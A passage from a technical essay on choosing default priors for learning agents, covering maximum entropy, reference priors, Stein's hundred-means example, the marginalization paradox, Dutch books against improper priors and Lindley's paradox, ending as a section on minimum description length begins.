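The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld extended the objection to learners that receive new odds for two events. Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem is an example. A soldier is equally likely to be in Blue or Red territory, and Red territory has two equally likely sectors. A radio message tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in the first sector. If she adopts the distribution that fits the message and is closest to her old one in relative entropy, her probability of being in Blue territory rises from 0.5 to 0.533. Any odds other than even would also raise it, though the message seems irrelevant to whether she is in Blue or Red territory. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, argue that simple conditioning can handle the case and gives answers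 that agree fully with intuition.

Tribus and Motroni quickly defended Jaynes in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, denying that there was any inconsistency. Shimony, in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973), rejected another defence and extended the original critique. Part of the trouble is that a report of an average can mean different things. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, points out that the usual method sets the learner's expected value equal to the average observed in the data. He finds Jaynes's argument for this step unsatisfactory and shows that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities. Twenty rolls that average 4.5 are data, and a learner with a prior over the frequencies can condition on them.

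In *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, Williamson (2009) gives the boldest reply, accepting that the two methods disagree and faulting conditioning. In one of his examples, an agent gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes, and 0.1 to the claim being true and Peterson, a Scandinavian, being a Swede. When the agent learns that the claim is true, conditioning gives a probability of 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, that Peterson is a Swede. Maximum entropy gives 0.8, which is clearly more sensible.

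But the fault is in the agent's prior. An agent that expected to be guided by the statistic would have started with a probability of 0.16 for the combination, and conditioning would then have given 0.8. The example gives good reason not to let people hold any coherent prior they like, but little reason to reject updating by Bayes' rule. A reviewer of Williamson's book for the Mathematical Association of America found his case ingenious but thought the matter far from settled.

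The objection holds against an agent that maximizes entropy afresh whenever it hears a new average, but not against a designer who uses the rule once, to set the prior, and has the agent condition from then on. Jaynes used it this way in 1968 for the position of an impurity atom in a crystal. He set the prior using an average from X-ray experiments, then used Bayes' theorem to update on the results of firing neutrons at the crystal. If an agent learns only that some event has happened, giving that event a probability of one and otherwise staying as close as possible to the old distribution produces the same result as conditioning. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) reports continuing disagreement about whether maximizing entropy or conditioning is more fundamental. A designer doesn't need to settle that, but does have to decide whether a known average goes into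 the prior as a constraint or counts as the first piece of evidence. For the three-sided die with an average of 2.5, the probability of a two is 0.268 if the average is a constraint and 0.25 if it is evidence.

### A guarantee that depends on the loss

Maximum entropy also has a justification that does not depend on what it means to be ignorant. *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004), which develops a result of Flemming Topsøe's, treats forecasting as a game. The forecaster announces probabilities for the six faces, and an opponent called Nature chooses any die with an average of 4.5. The forecaster is scored by expected log loss. The forecaster's minimax strategy, the one with the smallest worst-case loss, is to announce the maximum entropy distribution.

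The proof uses the exponential form of the maximum entropy probabilities. If the forecaster announces them, the log loss on face *i* is a constant minus a multiple of *i*, so the expected loss depends only on the die's average, which Nature can't change. It is 2.328 bits whether the die shows only fours and fives or only ones and sixes. If the forecaster announces any other distribution, Nature can make the expected loss more than 2.328 bits by choosing the maximum entropy distribution as the true die.

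The guarantee covers only expected log loss. If the agent uses the same probabilities as betting odds, it will pay $34.70 for a ticket that pays $100 on a six, and if the die shows only fours and fives, it will lose the $34.70 every time. Grunwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, had already used the game to distinguish between ways of applying a maximum entropy distribution. He argues that this distinction avoids many of the cases where the answer depends on how one represents the problem.

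Grünwald and Dawid extend the theorem to other losses. Each loss has its own entropy, the smallest expected loss that someone who knows the true distribution can achieve. Under broad conditions, maximizing that entropy leads to the minimax strategy for that loss.

Take squared error. For each face, subtract the forecast from 1 if the face came up and from 0 if it did not, then square the differences and add them up. The entropy is now 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and its slope with respect to *p*ᵢ is −2*p*ᵢ. With the same two constraints, the Lagrange method gives a straight line where log loss gave an exponential curve:

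*p*ᵢ = 1/6 + (*i* − 3.5)/17.5

A third possibility is that the learner has to name one face and loses 1 if the guess is wrong. The entropy is then 1 minus the largest probability, and it is highest when faces three to six each have probability 1/4.

| Loss | One | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Squared error | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 |
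| Wrong guess | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every row starts from the same knowledge about the die, so the differences come from how each loss function penalizes errors. Log loss heavily penalizes giving a low probability to something that happens, so its default keeps more weight on a one. A forecaster who announces the squared-error probabilities can have an expected log loss as high as 2.80 bits, on the die with only ones and sixes, which is worse than the 2.585 bits from ignoring the average and calling the die fair. Under squared error, the straight line guarantees an expected loss of 0.776, while the exponential distribution can give an expected loss of up to 0.823.

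Jaynes doubted that any other measure of uncertainty could have the same support as the logarithmic one. His counting argument does single it out for someone who is predicting long-run frequencies and considers all sequences equally likely. Log loss is also the natural penalty in data compression, and for a gambler who reinvests their winnings and wants them to grow as fast as possible. For an agent with other aims, Grünwald and Dawid's theorem gives other distributions the same minimax justification. Grünwald and Dawid don't advocate the minimax approach, and they warn that it has problems and that the conflict with Bayesian updating carries over to the generalized versions.

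A default designed for one loss can permanently mislead an agent that also uses it as a prior. The distribution for wrong guesses gives ones and twos zero probability, though the die with only ones and sixes shows a one on 30% of rolls. The distribution for squared error also gives them zero probability when the average is higher, such as 5, where the one for log loss gives a one a probability of about 0.02. If a designer uses these zeros as the agent's beliefs about which face a hidden die is showing, no later clue can convince the agent that the face is a one.

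## Reference priors and a model with a hundred unknown means

A default prior that suits one question can mislead a learner on another, even when the model and the data stay the same. The statistician Charles Stein published the standard example in 1959. Suppose a factory has 100 machines, and machine *i* is out of adjustment by an unknown amount μᵢ, which can be positive or negative. An inspector measures each machine once, and the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The factory's losses depend on Q, the sum of the squares of the 100 amounts, so the inspector wants to estimate Q.

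### How harmless priors mislead together

For any one machine, the flat prior works as well as it did for the potato on the balance. The posterior for μᵢ is a bell curve centered on the reading *x*ᵢ with a standard deviation of 1. In repeated use, its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time.

Suppose Q is really 100. The errors make *x*ᵢ² larger than μᵢ² by 1 on average, so the squared readings add up to about 200. It would be sensible to subtract the extra 100, but a learner with flat priors adds another 100, because the average of μᵢ² under a bell curve around *x*ᵢ is *x*ᵢ² + 1. Its posterior for Q is centred near 300 with a standard deviation of about 32, so the true value is more than six standard deviations below the centre.

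More machines make this worse. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) show in *Overall Objective Priors* that the estimate is too high by 2 per machine. With a single machine that is out by 1, the posterior standard deviation is about 3, so the excess is easy to miss. But the excess grows in proportion to the number of machines, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 such machines, the true value would be 63 standard deviations below the estimate.

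This happens because a flat prior on 100 numbers is far from flat on the sum of their squares, Q. The values that give a Q below some limit fill a ball in 100-dimensional space, whose volume grows as the 50th power of the limit. The flat prior therefore gives Q between 200 and 400 about a quadrillion times as much weight as Q between 100 and 200.

A very wide but proper prior doesn't help. If the learner gives each μᵢ a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1,000, its posterior average for Q falls only from 300 to 299.5. This prior looks vague about each machine, but before any measurement it assigns 95% probability to Q being between 74,000 and 130,000. Berger and his co-authors consider such priors more dangerous than flat ones. When a flat prior leads to an improper posterior, the computation usually fails in a way the user notices, whereas the wide proper prior gives an essentially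 arbitrary answer.

### Bernardo's construction

In *Reference Analysis*, Bernardo (2005) sets out the rule for reference priors that he introduced in 1979. The user names a quantity of interest, and the rule selects the prior under which data could be expected to provide the most information about it.

The expected information from an experiment is the relative entropy between posterior and prior, averaged over the possible results. If a learner gives equal weight to the two possible biases of the coin, 40% and 60% heads, one toss yields 0.029 bits on average, and the total approaches 1 bit as the tosses continue. If it starts with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it can expect to learn no more than 0.47 bits, however many times the coin is tossed. Equal weights leave the most to learn, and for any finite list of possibilities the reference prior is the maximum entropy distribution.

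When the bias can be anything from 0 to 1, the answer depends on the number of tosses. If there will be only one, the prior with the highest expected information puts half its weight on a coin that always lands heads and half on a coin that always lands tails, since one toss then settles the matter. This would be an absurd prior for most coins. Bernardo instead imagines repeating the experiment without limit and maximizes the gap between the prior and perfect knowledge. That gap is infinite for a continuous quantity, so he compares the information from different priors and takes the limit of the differences. In regular cases the result is

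prior(θ) ∝ exp(average of log posterior(θ) after *k* repetitions), for very large *k*

The average is over the results that the experiment would produce if θ were the true value. The formula isn't circular, because after enough repetitions the posterior hardly depends on the prior. The formula gives more weight to values of θ that the data would determine more precisely. In a regular model with one parameter, the posterior becomes a narrow bell curve whose height is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, so the reference prior is the Jeffreys prior.

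With two parameters, the user has to say which one matters. Bernardo holds that parameter fixed and derives a reference prior for the other. He then averages the model over this prior, which leaves a model with only the important parameter, and derives a reference prior for that parameter. The product of the two priors is the reference prior for the pair. If the first prior is improper, he does the calculation on bounded regions and lets them grow. With more parameters, the user ranks them all by importance, and the calculation starts from the least important.

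### The reference prior for the sum of squares

For the machines, let *r* be the square root of Q, and think of the 100 unknown amounts as an arrow of length *r*. Once the length is fixed, only the arrow's direction remains unknown, and the rule spreads the weight evenly over all directions. Repeated measurements would pin down *r* equally well whatever its value, so the rule gives *r* a flat prior. In terms of the original amounts, this is

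prior(μ₁, …, μ₁₀₀) ∝ 1/*r*⁹⁹

The factor cancels the growth in volume that misled the learner with flat priors. The range of Q from 200 to 400 now has only 1.4 times the weight of the range from 100 to 200. If the squared readings add up to 200, the posterior for Q has a mean of about 101 and a standard deviation of about 25.

Berger, Bernardo and Sun think this prior would also work for the individual machines. It pulls every estimate towards zero, here by about half, which lowers the expected total squared error from 100 to about 50. But the total can be low even when the estimate for one machine is far off. Suppose one machine is out by 10 and the other 99 are perfectly adjusted, so that Q is again 100. The estimate for the faulty machine is about 10 with the flat prior, but about 5, give or take 1, with the reference prior. An inspector who has to find the faulty machine would do better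 with the flat prior.

### A different question about the same data

Bernardo describes a question somebody asked him in the Galápagos Islands in the 1980s. Zoologists examine 225 randomly chosen turtles on an island, and all of them differ from mainland turtles in the same way. Do all the turtles on the island share the difference?

If the quantity of interest is the number of turtles with the difference, the reference prior gives equal weight to every number from zero to the whole population. On an island with 10,000 turtles, the probability that all of them have it is then 226/10,001, or about 2%. If the quantity of interest is whether all of them have it, the reference prior assigns probability one half to all of them having it and divides the other half among the remaining numbers. The same 225 turtles now give a probability above 99.5% that all of them have it. Jeffreys had already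 set aside prior probability for such extremes, and Bernardo's rule does so automatically when the user chooses this second quantity of interest.

Bernardo denies that anyone's beliefs should change with their interests. He presents reference priors as formal standards for scientific communication and compares them to a jury chosen from people with no connection to the case. This is a reasonable defence for a scientist who publishes one analysis of one question. But an agent has to act on many questions at once. If it used both priors, it would assign the same claim about the turtles a probability of 2% under one and over 99.5% under the other, and a trader could make a guaranteed profit from it.

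The rule does improve on flat priors for other awkward quantities. Bernardo simulates estimating the product of two positive means, each measured once, as when a surveyor wants the area of a field. If both true means are 1, their product should fall below the posterior's 5% point in 5% of repetitions. It does so in 2.4% with a flat prior and 4.7% with the reference prior.

### The marginalization paradox

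Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek showed in 1973 that in some models no single default prior can serve every question. Their paradox arises for the balance with unknown mean μ and unknown standard deviation σ, under the prior 1/σ that Jeffreys preferred. Suppose that the quantity of interest is φ = μ/σ, the size of the mean relative to the errors. The posterior for φ then depends on the readings only through

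*t* = (sum of the readings)/√(sum of the squared readings)

The distribution of *t* depends only on φ, so a colleague who knows only *t* should be able to reach the same posterior by starting from some prior for φ and applying Bayes' rule to *t*. But no prior for φ produces that posterior.

Two readings are enough to show that no prior for φ makes the colleague agree with the first learner in every case. If the readings are −1 and 1, then *t* is 0, and the two agree only if the colleague's prior is flat. But if the readings are 0 and 1, then *t* is 1, and the first learner gives a probability of 0.75 that μ is positive, while the colleague with the flat prior gives 0.85.

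One reply is that the improper prior causes the paradox. Proper priors cannot produce it, because both learners would then be calculating conditional probabilities from the same joint distribution. This is correct, but a designer still has to choose a proper prior, and the example of the machines shows that a wide one can conceal a lot.

Bernardo accepts the result and stops using a single prior for every question. His reference prior for φ is proportional to 1/√(1 + φ²/2). Under this prior, a learner that sees all the readings agrees with one that sees only *t*. But a learner that asks about μ and then about μ/σ has to change its prior between the two questions.

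### One prior for many questions

*Overall Objective Priors* looks for a way to avoid these changes. The easiest case is a model in which every parameter has the same reference prior. For the balance, 1/σ is the reference prior for both the mean and the standard deviation. Bernardo tests this prior by calculating the probability that a third reading will fall between the first two. That probability is 1/3, because each of the three readings is equally likely to be the middle one. The prior 1/σ gives 1/3, while the general Jeffreys rule, which uses 1/σ², gives 1/2. But 1/σ fails for the ratio μ/σ.

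When the reference priors differ, Berger, Bernardo and Sun look for a compromise prior whose posteriors are close, in average relative entropy, to those the separate reference priors would give. They apply this to a table with 1,000 cells and only three observations, two in one cell and one in another. Jeffreys's prior acts like half an imaginary observation in every cell, or 500 in all, so the two cells that contain all the data get a combined probability of only 0.8%. The compromise prior acts roughly like a single imaginary observation spread over the whole table, so the two cells get probabilities of about 0.5 and 0.25, and every other cell gets about 1 in 4,000.

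The three statisticians call these results sensible, and they are if a few cells account for most of the observations. That may well be true for an agent that has tried an action three times, with 1,000 possible outcomes. But if all 1,000 outcomes are equally likely, nearly every new observation falls in an empty cell, and on those observations the compromise loses about 2 bits more than Jeffreys's prior does. With so few data, the default builds in a strong assumption about how concentrated the outcomes are.

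Their favourite method, where it applies, is to build a hierarchy. For the machines, the learner treats the 100 amounts as draws from one bell curve around zero with an unknown variance τ², and gives τ² the reference prior 1/(1 + τ²). The learner then infers from the readings how widely the machines vary, and uses this to estimate the amount for each one. The resulting prior is close to 1/*r*⁹⁹. A hierarchy assumes that the machines are alike in some sense. That is a substantial judgement, and it fails when a single machine is very different from the rest.

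Mixing priors is less reliable. In a model of two correlated measurements, a simple average of two standard priors did worse than either prior alone, although their geometric average did well. The three statisticians also know of no multi-parameter model for which they would recommend Jeffreys's general rule.

Datta and Liseo (2015), in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, object that the compromise depends on which quantities the user lists, so it can't be called an overall prior. A second *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) asks what to do when there are more quantities of interest than parameters. In their *Rejoinder*, Berger, Bernardo and Sun largely concede, saying that there can probably never be an objective prior that is optimal for everything and that they have given up on finding a general solution after many years of work. They also say it is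 a mystery to them why reference priors work so well.

For large models, they advise using a good default prior for each component, though nothing guarantees that it will remain good in the full model. They warn that a model's standard default can be terrible when the model sits at a higher level of a hierarchy. They also agree with another discussant, Judith Rousseau, that finding one prior for all likely questions may be impossible in nonparametric models, which have no fixed list of parameters. In these models, it can be hard to find a prior that works for even one question.

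### Eight priors for choosing variables

A related problem arises when a learner must decide which of many variables matter. Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi (2026), in *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection*, begin with the oldest default, which gives every combination of variables the same prior probability. This amounts to giving each variable an independent 50% chance of mattering. For a million genes, it implies a probability of about 95% that between 499,000 and 501,000 of them influence the disease. As with the machines, a prior that looks neutral about each item puts most of its probability on a narrow range of totals.

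In a study of 4,088 genes, this prior left most genes with a posterior probability of around one half. Jeffreys suggested an alternative that gives each *number* of variables the same probability and divides that probability equally among the combinations of that size. This alternative gave one gene a posterior probability of 0.97 and 97% of the genes a posterior probability below 0.005.

But Jeffreys's alternative did badly in a study of childhood obesity with 47 variables, where the model that included all 47 had the highest posterior probability. It is the only model of that size, so it has a prior probability of 1/48, while the roughly 16 trillion models with 23 variables share the same amount.

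The paper compares eight priors on eight desirable properties. None has all eight, but two have seven. Jeffreys's alternative lacks only the property that no model should start with a higher probability than a smaller one. The "half-p" prior, in which each variable's chance of mattering is itself uniform between zero and about one half, lacks only the property that each variable should start with a 50% chance of mattering. The paper advises against Jeffreys's alternative because of the one property it lacks, so counting properties is not enough to choose a prior.

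Berger and colleagues hoped to recommend one prior for general use but report that they could not. They suggest the half-p prior to users who are content to rule out large models quickly. For others, the choice depends on whether a variable's chance of mattering should fall as more variables are added, which users have to judge from their knowledge of the subject. It should fall if the extra variables are mostly junk, but arguably not if there is a scientific reason to include each one.

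### Public standards and calibrated answers

Berger argued in 2004 that default priors are needed because scientists and governments want statistics to look objective, and he called this "at once the heart, and the superficiality" of his position. A regulator has good reason not to build expert opinions about a new drug into the analysis, because most of the scientists who know the drug well work for the company that makes it.

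He also cites how well the priors perform. The psychiatrist Douglas Mossman wanted an interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease, which depends on three unknown proportions. Berger told him to give each proportion a Jeffreys prior, draw 10,000 random values from the posteriors, and read off the middle 95% of the resulting probabilities, which Mossman could do in a spreadsheet. In simulations with 20 observations for each proportion, these intervals missed the true value between 4.7% and 5.6% of the time. Intervals from a standard log-odds method missed between 0.2% and 4.4% of the time and were longer on average. Berger had not derived the reference prior for this question, but with only three parameters, using Jeffreys priors instead did little harm.

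Liu (2026), in *Inferential Models*, accepts that such intervals are often excellent but thinks the prior gets too much credit. On this view, the flat prior succeeds for a single mean because its intervals contain the true value at their stated rate, which does not make every probability calculated from that prior trustworthy. Stein's example supports this point. Liu advises people with real prior information to use it, as a subjectivist would, and people without any not to pretend that a formula has supplied it.

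With Jeffreys's rule, the order of the data can affect what a learner infers about a correlation, as it did for the coin tossed under two plans. In Liu's example, two measurements each have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation ρ is unknown. Their sum and difference are independent, and each carries information about ρ. A learner that starts with the sums gets a Jeffreys prior of 1/(1 + ρ), and one that starts with the differences gets 1/(1 − ρ). If both then use all the data, their odds for a correlation of 0.8 against one of −0.8 differ by a factor of 81. Applying the rule to all the data at once gives a third prior. Bernardo's construction cannot choose between these priors by ranking parameters, because there is only one parameter.

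Liu's alternative uses no prior. The reading of a balance is the true weight plus an unknown error whose distribution is known. The method predicts the error with a random interval around zero, designed to cover it often enough, and then works out which weights are compatible with the reading. Each claim about the weight gets a belief, which measures definite support, and a plausibility, which measures how far the data have failed to rule the claim out. If the balance shows 174.3 grams, the claim that the potato weighs more than 175 has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.48. The flat prior gives the same claim a probability of 0.24. If an agent is offered a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, it can use the flat prior to set a price of $24. Liu's method gives it a range from $0 to $48, and its designer has to add a rule for choosing a price within that range.

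## Betting against an agent with an improper prior

Traders in the earlier examples made money from agents that switched priors or departed from Bayes' rule. An agent that keeps one prior and always updates correctly can still lose money to a trader if the prior is improper.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together are certain to lose it money, like the two tickets that cost $105 and can pay only $100. A learning agent also sets prices after seeing data, so David Freedman and Roger Purves turned the test into a game in 1969. A master of ceremonies picks the true value of the parameter and draws data from the model. The agent and a trader both see the data, the agent announces its prices, and the trader chooses which tickets to buy or sell. The trader has a Dutch book if some strategy has an expected profit above a fixed positive amount for every possible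 value of the parameter.

This loss is weaker than the one in the two-ticket example because the agent can win individual rounds. Eaton and Freedman (2004), in *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors*, remark that some see the change as a small variation on de Finetti's test, while others find it subversive. The difference between the two kinds of loss hardly matters for an agent that trades repeatedly.

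### A path that cancels its own steps

In 1976 Mervyn Stone, one of the discoverers of the marginalization paradox, published an example in which a robot steps north, south, east or west at random and records its path. If a step reverses the last one on the record, the robot erases both. After many steps, it takes one more and shows the agent the resulting record. The agent has to infer what the record was before that last step.

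Whatever the earlier path was, only one of the four directions reverses its final step, so the chance of a cancellation is 1/4, or zero if the earlier record was empty.

Suppose the agent sees the record "north, north". Either the earlier record was "north" and the robot added a step, or it was "north, north" followed by north, east or west, and the robot's last step cancelled the third. Each of these four earlier paths leads to the observed record with probability 1/4. Under a flat prior over paths they are therefore equally likely, and the agent gives a cancellation a probability of 3/4. It gives the same probability for every other record except an empty one, which makes the agent certain of a cancellation.

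The agent will therefore pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the last step was a cancellation. The ticket is worth at most $25, so the agent loses at least $50 per ticket on average. The trader needs no private information and can sell the same ticket every round.

An agent with this fault predicts worse than it could, even if it never bets. Eaton and Sudderth (1999), in *Consistency and strong inconsistency of group-invariant predictive inferences*, show that for any such predictor, another has a smaller average squared error at every parameter value. In Stone's example, the average squared error is about 0.44 for a forecast of 3/4 and 0.19 for a forecast of 1/4.

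The cause is the same one that misled the inspector with 100 machines. There are 4 paths of one step, 12 of two steps and 36 of three, so the flat prior gives each length three times the total weight of the length before it. The prior odds are therefore nine to one that the path is one step longer than the record rather than one step shorter. The data favour the shorter path by only three to one, so the posterior odds of a cancellation are three to one.

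Druilhet (2017), in *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments*, gives every path length the same weight and divides that weight equally among the paths of that length. This prior is also improper, because path length has no upper limit, but it gives a cancellation the correct probability of 1/4 for records of two or more steps. So infinite total weight alone does not explain the loss.

### Which improper priors pass the test

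*On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility* (Heath and Sudderth, 1976) proves that an agent is safe in this game if and only if its probabilities come from a finitely additive prior. Such a prior has a total weight of one, but its probabilities only have to add up when a set is split into finitely many pieces. One example is a limit of the uniform distributions between −*n* and *n* as *n* grows, which gives every bounded interval probability zero and the whole line probability one.

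Several standard priors pass the test, including the flat prior for the potato on the balance and the prior 1/σ when the balance's errors have an unknown spread. The flat prior for the 100 machines also passes, even though it overestimates the sum of squares, Q, by about 200. If Q is really 100, the agent will typically pay about $99 for a ticket that pays $100 only if Q exceeds 200, and it will lose that money. This is not a Dutch book, because the agent would profit if Q did exceed 200. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence in favor of a prior.

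A flat prior fails for some quantities that must be positive. In Heath and Sudderth's example, a reading is equally likely to fall anywhere from half the true value θ to one and a half times it, so it is at least as large as θ half the time. An agent with a flat prior over positive values gives this event a probability of (log 3 − log 2)/log 3, or 0.369. The agent therefore charges $36.91 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event occurs, although the ticket's expected payout is $50. The prior 1/θ, which Jeffreys used for positive quantities, gives the correct probability of 1/2.

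Jeffreys's general rule fails in a more common problem. Suppose each item from a factory has *p* measurements, which follow bell curves around zero with unknown variances and correlations. The agent sees *n* items and predicts the measurements of the next one. Eaton and Freedman prove that the Jeffreys prior allows a Dutch book whenever *p* is at least 2 and *n* is at least *p*.

Suppose the agent has seen two items with two measurements each. The trader bets that the square of the next item's first measurement will be smaller than the sum of the squares of the first measurements already seen. The probability of this is 1/√2, or about 0.707, whatever the variances and correlation. The agent assigns it 0.5, so the trader pays $50 for a ticket with an expected payout of $70.71. The bet doesn't involve the second measurement, and an agent that ignored it and applied Jeffreys's rule to the first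 alone would get the right probability.

More data helps only if the items sufficiently outnumber the measurements per item. Suppose the agent has seen 100 items, and the bet is that the square of the next item's first measurement will be below the average of those squares so far. The true probability is 68%. With two measurements per item, the agent's probability is off by about 0.2 percentage points, but with 50 it is only 52%.

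Eaton and Sudderth show that in problems with enough symmetry, at most one prediction rule that respects the symmetry can be safe. The only candidate is the rule that comes from the right-invariant prior, which statisticians derive from the symmetry much as Jaynes derived 1/*r* from clocks that run at different speeds. *Optimality of the Right-Invariant Prior* (2024) studies the worst-case log loss of this prior's predictions relative to the truth.

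Whether that rule is safe depends on which symmetries the designer chooses. It is safe with shifts and changes of scale, but the set of all invertible linear changes to several measurements is too large to guarantee safety. In *Dutch book in simple multivariate normal prediction*, Eaton (2008) uses a smaller set and obtains a safe prior for the factory problem. He also shows that the obvious alternative, a bell curve with the variances and correlations estimated from the sample, allows a Dutch book. The drawback of his safe prior is that its predictions depend on which measurement comes first in the list.

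Fienberg cites Eaton and Freedman's result as evidence that objective priors fail because they lack real foundations. The result does show that a formal rule does not guarantee a safe prior, but it does not rule out the priors that pass the betting test.

### A wide prior in a comparison of hypotheses

The width of a prior can matter enormously even when the prior is proper. Suppose an agent compares the null hypothesis, that an effect is exactly zero, with the alternative that it is not. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the null divided by their probability under the alternative, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by it. The alternative needs a prior for the size of the effect. Let this be a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of τ, measured in standard errors of the estimate. If the estimate is *z* standard errors from zero, then

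Bayes factor for the null = √(1 + τ²) × e^(−(*z*²/2) × τ²/(1 + τ²))

The table gives results for an estimate three standard errors from zero, which an ordinary significance test would treat as strong evidence of an effect. The agent starts with even odds.

| Width τ | Bayes factor for the null | Probability of an effect | Estimated size, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.055 | 95% | 2.70 |
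| 10 | 0.12 | 90% | 2.97 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 50% | 3.00 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 8% | 3.00 |
| 10,000 | 111 | 0.9% | 3.00 |

As the width of the alternative grows from about 10 to 10,000, the estimated effect size barely changes, but the odds move from more than eight to one for an effect to 111 to one against it. A wide alternative spreads its probability over huge effects that the data rule out, so it assigns little probability to the observed data. If real effects are usually around 10 standard errors, an agent that uses a width of 10,000 will sell a ticket worth about $90 for 89 cents.

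Dennis Lindley published a version of this paradox in 1957, and Maurice Bartlett pointed out the role of the prior's width in a reply the same year. In Lindley's version the prior stays fixed while the sample grows, which shrinks the standard error and so increases τ. If the prior is as wide as the spread of a single observation, a result three standard errors from zero gives even odds at about 8,100 observations and favours the null in larger samples.

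An improper flat prior does not determine the Bayes factor, because the prior's constant is arbitrary. Multiplying the prior by 1,000 leaves the estimated size the same but divides the Bayes factor by 1,000. Jeffreys knew that he could not use his estimation priors for Bayes factors. Kass and Wasserman explain that for the mean of a bell curve he chose a Cauchy distribution, a proper prior with heavy tails. They consider it reasonable to use a prior that carries as much information as one observation. These conventions are sensible, but the agent's conclusion depends directly on the prior width they set.

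### Improper priors as approximations

Berger defends improper priors by arguing that the main objective methods lead to proper posteriors that approximate those from proper priors. This defense works for the example of the potato on the balance.

In Stone's example, a proper prior can agree with the flat prior on any fixed record, but not on average over the records the agent expects. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to every path of up to *M* steps. For any particular record, once *M* is large enough, the probability of a cancellation is 3/4, just as with the flat prior. But this agent expects a record of *M* or *M* + 1 steps about two-thirds of the time, and such a record rules out a cancellation. Averaged over all the records it expects, its probability of a cancellation is the correct 1/4.

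Stone therefore wanted the approximation to hold for the data that the proper prior leads the agent to expect. Kass and Wasserman report that Heath and Sudderth later proved this condition equivalent to safety in the betting game, as long as finitely additive priors count as proper. Heath and Sudderth (1989) also give conditions under which an improper prior leads to safe posteriors, in *Coherent Inference from Improper Priors and from Finitely Additive Priors*. *Improper versus finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2021) treats improper and finitely additive priors as two different limits of sequences of countably additive priors. As a flat prior widens, the improper limit preserves the relative weights of intervals, and the finitely additive limit preserves the total probability of one.

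Cutting the flat prior off at *M* steps makes it proper and rules out a Dutch book, but it may not reduce the agent's losses. The agent now buys the $75 ticket only when the record is shorter than *M* steps. If the earlier path had *M* or *M* − 1 steps, its expected gain is $6.25. For nearly all shorter paths, its expected loss is still $50. Its prior gives the first case a probability of 8/9 and the second 1/9, so it calculates that the bet is fair. But if the designer sets *M* at several million to be safe, and real paths have a few hundred thousand steps, the agent loses an average of $50 each time it plays.

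Kass and Wasserman draw a similar lesson from improper posteriors. They take a default prior's bad behavior as a warning that the problem is hard and that a wide proper prior needs care too. Their example is a hierarchical model in which the data provide little information about how much the groups vary. In a simplified version, five machines vary around zero with an unknown spread τ, and an inspector measures each once with a standard error of 1. The squared readings sum to 5, which is what measurement error alone would produce on average.

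The prior 1/τ on the spread τ gives an improper posterior because it puts infinite weight near zero. If the designer makes the posterior proper by ruling out values of τ below one thousandth, the posterior probability that τ is below 0.1 is about 65%. With a limit of one millionth, it is about 83%, and it approaches 100% as the limit approaches zero. The designer can't use the data to choose the limit.

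Kass and Wasserman consider improper posteriors and hidden effects in models with many parameters more worrying in practice than Dutch books. That seems right for a statistician who publishes an analysis, but anyone who offers to trade gives other people a reason to look for Dutch books.

### An agent that others can trade with

Berger thinks the betting test is too strict for communicating information. If a balance with a standard error of 1 shows *x*, almost every objective method gives a probability of 1/2 that the true value is below *x*. At that probability, a ticket that pays $100 costs $50. A trader can expect to profit by betting that the true value is below every positive reading and above every negative one. The expected profit per ticket is $15.87 if the true value is 1 and 13 cents if it is 3. It is positive for every true value but shrinks towards zero as the value grows. The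 flat prior therefore still passes Heath and Sudderth's test, which a prior fails only if the expected profit stays above some fixed positive amount for every true value.

A scientist can reasonably ignore this problem because nobody will bet against the published interval, but an agent that posts prices can't, particularly if most true values are close to zero. The blog post *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019) objects that after an estimate one standard error above zero, a flat prior gives an 84% probability that the true value is positive. An agent using that prior would offer five-to-one odds on a result that could easily be noise. If the true values it encounters are normally distributed around zero, with half the standard deviation of the measurement errors, the correct probability is 67%, so the agent would pay $84 for a ticket worth $67 that pays $100 if the true value is positive.

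Many agents can be safe only if their conclusions come from a proper prior. Lane and Sudderth (1983) show in *Coherent and Continuous Inference* that this holds when the model varies continuously with the parameter, the agent's conclusions vary continuously with its observations, and either the possible parameters or the possible observations form a closed and bounded set. A sensor with a finite number of possible readings meets the last condition.

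A proper prior guarantees only that no trader can profit under every possible truth. A real trader needs to profit only under the truths that actually occur, and can choose the question on which the agent's prior is worst, such as the length of a path or a sum of squares. The designer can look for such questions first by simulating situations the agent is likely to meet and searching for bets it would consistently misprice. But this requires the designer to specify which situations are likely, and a default prior was supposed to make that information unnecessary.

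## Minimum description length and sequences with no assumed source

A designer who searches for mispriced bets has to decide which situations the agent is likely to meet. The minimum description length (MDL) approach avoids that decision by comparing a learner with its rivals on every possible sequence of data. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) summarizes it as the principle that the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation of them.

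### Codes as probabilities

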